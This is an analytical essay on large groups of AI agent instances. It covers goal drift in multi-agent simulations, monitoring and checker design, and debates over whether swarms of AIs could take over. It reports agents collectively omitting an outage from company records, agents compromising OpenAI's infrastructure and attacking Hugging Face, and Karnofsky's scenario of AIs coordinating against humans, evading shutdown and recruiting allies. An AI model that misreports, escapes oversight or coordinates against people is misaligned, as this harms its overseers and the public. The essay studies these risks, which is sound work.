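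The researchers also designed the tasks to make ethics and profit conflict, and the business rubric marked down proposals that switched to a more ethical problem. So the results show that organisations can be less ethical than their members, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

### The outage that disappeared from the records

The writer Rohit Krishnan found a similar problem in a smaller simulation, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*. Five agents ran a fictional service company's operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and risk departments. When a medical customer had an outage, the agents had to find out what had happened and keep the company's records accurate.

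The finance agent wrote about the timing of a release but didn't mention that somebody had decided to hold back an approval. The engineering agent used this account and left out the decision altogether. The operations agent then marked the job as needing only monitoring. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the story. The billing system still showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review.

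A single agent in the same scenario, with the same random seeds, kept the record accurate. Krishnan concludes that the agents were individually aligned and that the error came from their working together. Each agent described the outage from its department's point of view, and the others built on its omissions. Pressure from the company's leaders made no apparent difference.

Krishnan tried several other set-ups in which the group didn't drift. The agents stayed honest when the test looked like an invitation to lie, and the problem was too easy when they all had the same lasting document. Because he was looking for a set-up that produced drift, his result doesn't show how common drift is. But the attempts that didn't produce it suggest that keeping one shared record, instead of a separate version for each department, could help prevent it.

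### Ten departures among 10,000 instances

Even if drift is rare in a single instance, a large group gives it many chances to happen. Suppose each of 10,000 instances has an independent 0.1% chance of departing from its goal during a project. The expected number of departures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that at least one instance departs is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

A developer could easily miss a risk this small, because 1,000 tests of a single instance have a 37% chance of showing no departures.

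The harm from ten departures depends on what the instances can do. If each instance handles one refund, the retailer gets ten bad decisions out of 10,000, the same as it would expect from a single agent handling all the refunds with the same risk each time. But if any instance could publish the whole customer database, one departure would be enough to cause a disaster.

The harm also grows if a departing instance can sway others. Suppose each departure leads to an average of R more. If R is less than 1, the expected total from 10 initial departures is 10/(1 − R), which is 20 for R = 0.5 and 100 for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, departures can keep spreading until few instances are left to sway.

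R depends on the model, the value at stake and who reads whose messages. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured how far agents shift their answers about 56 human values after reading the answers of five others. When the others' average moved one point on a ten-point scale, the agent moved between 0.32 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.61 points (Gemma 3 27B) on average. If only one of the five moves, a five-point move shifts the average by one point, so averaging removes most of its influence.

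Concern for one's public image shifted much more easily than widely shared values such as true friendship, which were fairly stable. When the researchers shifted the first group in a series, values with a low sensitivity of 0.28 soon returned to normal in later groups, but those with a sensitivity of 0.98 stayed shifted. If these rates compound at each step, 0.2% of the original shift remains after five steps at a sensitivity of 0.28, and 90% remains at 0.98.

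Conformity can even protect a group from rare departures. If everyone sees everyone else's choices, ten dissenters among 10,000 hardly affect the majority. They are more dangerous if one of them is a coordinator. Suppose that in the earlier hierarchy of 10,000 workers under four layers of coordinators, a departing coordinator misdirects everyone beneath it. The workers' own departures spoil an expected ten jobs. Each layer of coordinators adds another ten, because higher layers have fewer coordinators but each controls proportionally more workers. The expected total is about 50 spoiled jobs, and there is a 0.1% chance that the top coordinator misdirects all 10,000 workers.

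All this assumes that departures are independent, which is doubtful for copies because the same misleading message could affect all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 depart together and a 99.9% chance that none do, though the expected number is still ten. Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which suggests a common cause or mutual influence rather than many separate accidents.

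### Would restarting the copies help?

An operator can delete an instance's context and start again with the original weights and instructions. This removes drift that built up in the context, but also everything useful the instance learned there. To keep that knowledge, the new instance has to read its predecessor's notes, which may pass on the drift. In Alisch and colleagues' experiment, an agent that restarted with another agent's accumulated state behaved like that agent from its next turn.

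Restarting instances one at a time may also fail if the group has drifted together. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' conformity experiment had no memory, so each was in effect a new instance every time it made a choice, but they still joined the majority they saw. In that case, the operator would have to restart the whole group at once and clear the shared record.

Restarting the copies can't fix a flaw in the weights, since every new copy would have it. It also wouldn't fix a problem caused by the roles the copies are given. If the retailer restarts its three copies and assigns them the same parts of the refund policy, they may well produce the same policy again.

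### Can fixed written goals prevent drift?

Clear written goals reduced drift in experiments by Arike and colleagues, and helped GPT-5-mini in particular in experiments by Menon and colleagues. But a written goal works only while the agent can see it. When a context window fills up, many systems replace older text with a summary. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that this summarising can delete rules that agents reliably obey when the rules are visible. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for basic safety rules.

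Chen's remedy is to always keep the rules in the context window instead of summarising them. This takes only about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests, though Chen also reports cases where it fails.

Agents can keep track of their goal and still fail because it is too narrow. Krishnan blames his agents' failure partly on how faithfully they followed their job descriptions. Copying the company's overall goal into every instance's instructions might help, but in the news task a team wrote down the right goal and still built a program that did the opposite, so someone also has to check the result.

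### Who checks the checkers?

Other instances can do some of this checking. Suppose a checker reviews all 10,000 instances from the example, catches 90% of departures and wrongly flags 1% of the instances that behave well. It would find nine of the ten expected departures but also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. A second review of the flagged cases could remove many of the false alarms, as long as the second checker doesn't make the same mistakes.

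The timing of the checks matters too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift emerges gradually from actions that each seem plausible. A checker that looks at one action at a time may miss the drift, while one that waits for the finished work may find it only after the agent has done a lot of work. A supervisor that follows the work as it happens could notice the drift earlier, but it needs enough of the history to compare current behavior with the original goal, and it must not start drifting itself because of that history.

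Checkers also need the power to stop the work. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, some agents objected, but the others could leave them out of the conversation. Requiring a reviewer to answer each objection before a proposal goes out would prevent this, though it wouldn't help if the reviewers approve whatever they receive.

Adding checkers helps most when they miss different things. If each one independently misses 10% of departures, three together miss 0.1%. But copies with the same blind spot may all miss the same 10%, so correlated errors limit cross-checking just as they limit voting.

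A flaw is most serious when the copies checking for it share it. Suppose a retailer uses copies of one model to decide refunds, and every copy distrusts customers who write poor English. A copy that reviews the decisions will agree that these customers seemed suspicious. New copies, clear instructions and unanimous reviews would not reveal the problem. A different model might notice it, though models from different companies also share many errors. The retailer would get better evidence from a source that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as delivery records that show whether the customers it refused were telling the truth.

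## How far do more instances extend what an AI can do in the world?

Delivery records can reveal an unfair refund policy because the copies don't control what happens to the parcels. Events outside the copies' control also limit what a large group of them can achieve, even if they share good values and coordinate perfectly. People disagree about how strict this limit is.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no smarter than people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if there were enough of them and they worked together. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, and left why AIs might want to do this for later essays.

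### Could numbers be enough?

Karnofsky starts with an AI that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do. His argument does not require an AI intelligent enough to invent decisive weapons or outwit everyone it deals with, as other writers, including Bostrom, had imagined.

His next premise is that training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Using a framework from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy:

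10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computation that produced the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

This estimate depends entirely on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run each copy. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be only 30 million. Today's best agents are also expensive. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars for 880,000 agent-hours, or very roughly $2 to $10 per agent-hour. At those prices, 300 million agents would cost between $5 trillion and $26 trillion a year. Prices may fall a long way, but for now a developer that has trained a model can't cheaply run that many copies of it.

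Karnofsky then expects the number of copies to grow. They could earn money to buy more hardware and do research that lets the same hardware run more copies. He thinks there could be billions of them, and their "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one.

He openly assumes, for the sake of argument, that they would coordinate against humanity. He says little about how, beyond noting that they could email each other. The assumption is a large one, because agents that share a goal often fail to build two compatible pieces of software. It isn't absurd, though, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves during the attack on Hugging Face.

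Finally, the copies would have to use their numbers to gain physical power. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies, rent property through them and eventually acquire robots and weapons. He asks readers to imagine another planet with about as many people as Earth, all highly skilled and trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

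The comparison leaves out that the AIs would run on computers that people could switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make their task harder, but expects a large population of AIs to find servers that are safe from shutdown. He also doubts that warning signs would be enough, because people in revolutions quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. A company can evidently still stop a large group of agents once it notices a problem. We can't infer from this what would happen if the agents had prepared for a shutdown, which is the case Karnofsky has in mind.

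### Does the better strategist win?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it would gain much from superior strategy.

Barak and Edelman distinguish work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from plans that people can judge only by their results, such as a company's strategy for the next decade. Greater intelligence helps a lot with the first kind of work, but it soon stops helping with strategy, which depends on many people's choices over many years that nobody can predict well. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and they expect the AI-run firm to have little or no advantage. An AI that tried to take over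 would likewise face people who had powerful AI tools of their own.

Barak and Edelman argue that quick reasoning is not the key to running a company. As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but the executives earned three times as much. If quick reasoning were the key, Barak and Edelman argue, boards would choose executives from the top 0.1%.

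The scores show whom companies promote, which is weaker evidence about what more intelligence would do for a company. Boards may value experience and contacts, and many of the highest scorers may prefer medicine. The data also don't cover abilities far beyond the human range. A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works much better than anything people can devise, so the authors would have to show that no such plan exists.

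AI systems can also handle longer tasks than they could in 2022, when the essay said that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, had achieved little outside games and simple settings. By September 2026, OpenAI said it had a system that could do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though this is still far from forming a strategy for the next decade.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, they only partly answer Karnofsky, whose AIs would win by being numerous. Their own account of history shows why numbers matter. They point out that language, printing and the internet let people combine their intelligence. They also credit the scientific revolution with raising the scale of the economy 10,000-fold, though people had much the same brains as hunter-gatherers. A new population of human-level minds might add a good deal to that growth,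 though it took people centuries to achieve.

### What better measurements buy

Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting, where sophisticated models lose their advantage over simple ones as the forecast looks further ahead. A short calculation shows how stubborn this limit can be. Suppose a forecast starts with a small error ε₀ that grows exponentially:

ε(t) = ε₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here τ is the *error-growth time*, in which the error becomes e times as large (about 2.7 times). If the forecast is useless once the error reaches E, it lasts for

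T = τ × ln(E/ε₀)

Measurements 1,000 times more precise make the initial error, ε₀, 1,000 times smaller. This extends the forecast by τ × ln(1,000), or about 6.9 error-growth times. If τ is two days, that is about two weeks. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another two weeks.

Adding instances is an inefficient way to gain this precision. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the error by a factor of the square root of n, so a thousandfold improvement takes a million measurements. A thousand instances would extend the forecast by about 3.5 error-growth times if each had its own instrument, but not at all if they all read the same one.

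The formula applies only loosely to human affairs. Barak and Edelman say they don't mean "chaotic" in the strict mathematical sense, and a war or a market has no agreed error-growth time. Unpredictability makes an elaborate ten-year plan much harder to carry out, but it limits reacting to changes much less. A driver can't predict where every car will be in ten minutes, but can still cross a city by watching the road and steering. A large group of instances that watched thousands of markets could notice changes early and revise its plans every hour, or prepare for a hundred outcomes without knowing which would happen.

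### Obstacles that lie outside the AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limits lie outside AI systems. They call their position AI as Normal Technology, after their 2025 essay. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, not that its effects will be small or predictable.

In their account, a better model affects society only after a long series of steps. Developers have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. An AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. A million extra programmers would presumably not have fixed that, since institutions also have to be able to adopt better software.

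Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can rely on controlling AI without making sure it has good values. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the project's scenario *AI 2027*, argued that evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think people are near the best possible score.

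Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never limited human ability to what biology alone allows. People forecast better with better polls, training and tools, including AI, and they think a good team with such help already forecasts nearly as well as the data allow. The two sides therefore disagree about how much avoidable error remains in the best human forecasts. Contests between AI systems and well-equipped teams could measure that.

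Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair point, because slow early adoption would look much the same whether or not faster adoption followed.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they may be wrong, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves. In September 2025 they thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. A year later, OpenAI reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, which it wants to have by March 2028. Adoption can also be very fast where there are few barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day. But inside OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February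 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to Willison (2026).

### What a thousand extra workers can speed up

Suppose a company assigns 1,000 instances to develop a heart drug. They can do many tasks at once, with some reading the literature while others design molecules or prepare applications for dozens of countries. They can also be available at all hours, so if a trial patient reports chest pain at three in the morning, an instance can read the report immediately and alert a doctor. And they can make many attempts, because a bad molecule in a simulation wastes only some computation. A single agent would have to neglect most of this work.

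A drug trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. More instances of an AI can choose better drugs to test, or look for an early sign that predicts survival, but they can't shorten the five years themselves. A drug company also needs laboratories, volunteers and a regulator's approval. More instances can write the applications faster, although the extra applications might only lengthen the regulator's queue. If desk work takes up two years of a ten-year drug project, doing it instantly still leaves eight years.

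AI companies also face limits on what they are permitted to do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class in one kind of training research fell by 59.2%. More agents couldn't have restored it, because the cause was the company's rules, not a shortage of workers. However, researchers moved much of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that covers one model may slow that model's development without slowing the company much.

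Making many attempts also works well only when failures do little harm. Failed proofs of a theorem can simply be discarded, but Karnofsky's AIs would have to approach people in secret. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help and one in 1,000 would report the approach to the police. A million approaches would produce about 100 allies and 1,000 police reports. Ten million would produce ten times as many of both. The AIs could choose their targets more carefully, but preparing carefully for each person would give up some of the advantage of numbers.

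Opponents can cancel the benefit of extra instances by adding their own. If one law firm uses 1,000 instances to find arguments in a lawsuit, it may overwhelm a firm that has none. If the other firm also uses 1,000, both will produce more documents, and the side that would have won without them may still win. Narayanan and Kapoor report that such escalation is common in legal services and scientific research, where the gains from AI often intensify competition without producing much value for society.

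### Much more code, slightly more software

If limits like these matter, we should expect people with AI tools to do much more work without getting proportionally better results. Two sets of figures fit this pattern, though neither is a test of swarms.

Naam compares a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher at OpenAI with a 1.6-fold rise in experiments. If the tokens alone had caused the extra experiments, a tenfold increase in tokens would have raised the number of experiments by only about 25%. The text of OpenAI's report gives neither the 124-fold nor the 1.6-fold figure, so Naam presumably worked them out from its charts. OpenAI says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that its computing power had also grown significantly. It expects overall progress to be slower than these measures of activity suggest.

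The comparison is hard to interpret because the agents did much more than start experiments. They also wrote code, monitored training runs and fixed technical problems, and fewer researchers came to some teams' office hours. The number of experiments also doesn't measure whether researchers were choosing better ones. But some of the extra experiments must have depended on the additional chips, so the tokens may have contributed less than the 1.6-fold rise suggests.

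The figures also come from a workplace where people remain in charge. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who runs four agents on separate tasks isn't running a swarm, and OpenAI didn't compare small groups of agents with large ones.

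The second set of figures comes from a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that complete whole tasks by themselves. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all of them.

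| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and publishing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. For a single stage with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, this gives an output of

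Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that reaches the stage and H is the human effort there, both relative to their starting levels. If human effort stays the same, twice as much code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount adds almost nothing to that.

Agents could raise this ceiling by taking over the reviewing too, but the software would still need users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover good ones. We can't tell which from the data.

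This study compares developers before and after they adopted tools, so it can't show what happens when 1,000 agents replace ten. It also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where finding an audience matters less. A coordinated group of agents that could write, review and test its own software might do considerably better, but it would still have to find customers, who have limited time to use apps.

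### The fair comparison is with an organisation

Comparing a swarm with one agent or one person can make it look more impressive than it is. Simon argued that organisations already help people cope with their individual limits. No employee of a car company could build a modern car alone, and no general can watch an entire front. Barak and Edelman note that a group of people with internet access can beat any individual at almost any intellectual task.

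Even the largest swarms don't put in an unusual number of working hours. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem put in as many hours as a company with 10,000 employees does in just over two weeks. Each agent wrote about 40 tokens per second, much faster than a person can, and they could all start on the same day without months of hiring and training. These are real advantages in speed and recruitment, but a company can already pursue many lines of work at once.

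Companies and states also have assets that don't appear in a headcount. An army has fuel, bases and ships as well as soldiers, so a population 100 times the size of the US armed forces isn't an army 100 times as strong. A government can collect taxes and issue permits, and it employs people in every town, who have the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described. Copies in a data centre have none of this unless somebody gives it to them or they acquire it.

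Rivals can run copies too. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord estimates, a swarm ten times the size of a rival's would work only about three to five times as fast on a single shared project. The larger swarm would still have an advantage, and a lead of a few months could be decisive in finding security holes. But it wouldn't necessarily have the enormous advantage it would have over opponents with no AI.

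Karnofsky considers whether many companies and governments with AI would keep each other in check. He thinks this wouldn't help if AIs everywhere were willing to side with each other against people, because the instances defending a company's network would then be on the attackers' side. His argument therefore depends on AIs with different owners coordinating with each other. If only 1% of 300 million copies turned against their owners, the other 297 million could help people find those 3 million, secure the computers they wanted to use, and compete with them for money and servers.

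Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily be safer. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world with few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Plenty of computing power would be available for rent, and a single escaped AI could use it to copy itself with little competition. A world with many AIs has more defenders, but copies of one model may share the flaw that made the first 1% turn. How many of the remaining 297 million would still be defenders depends on how independent their failures are.
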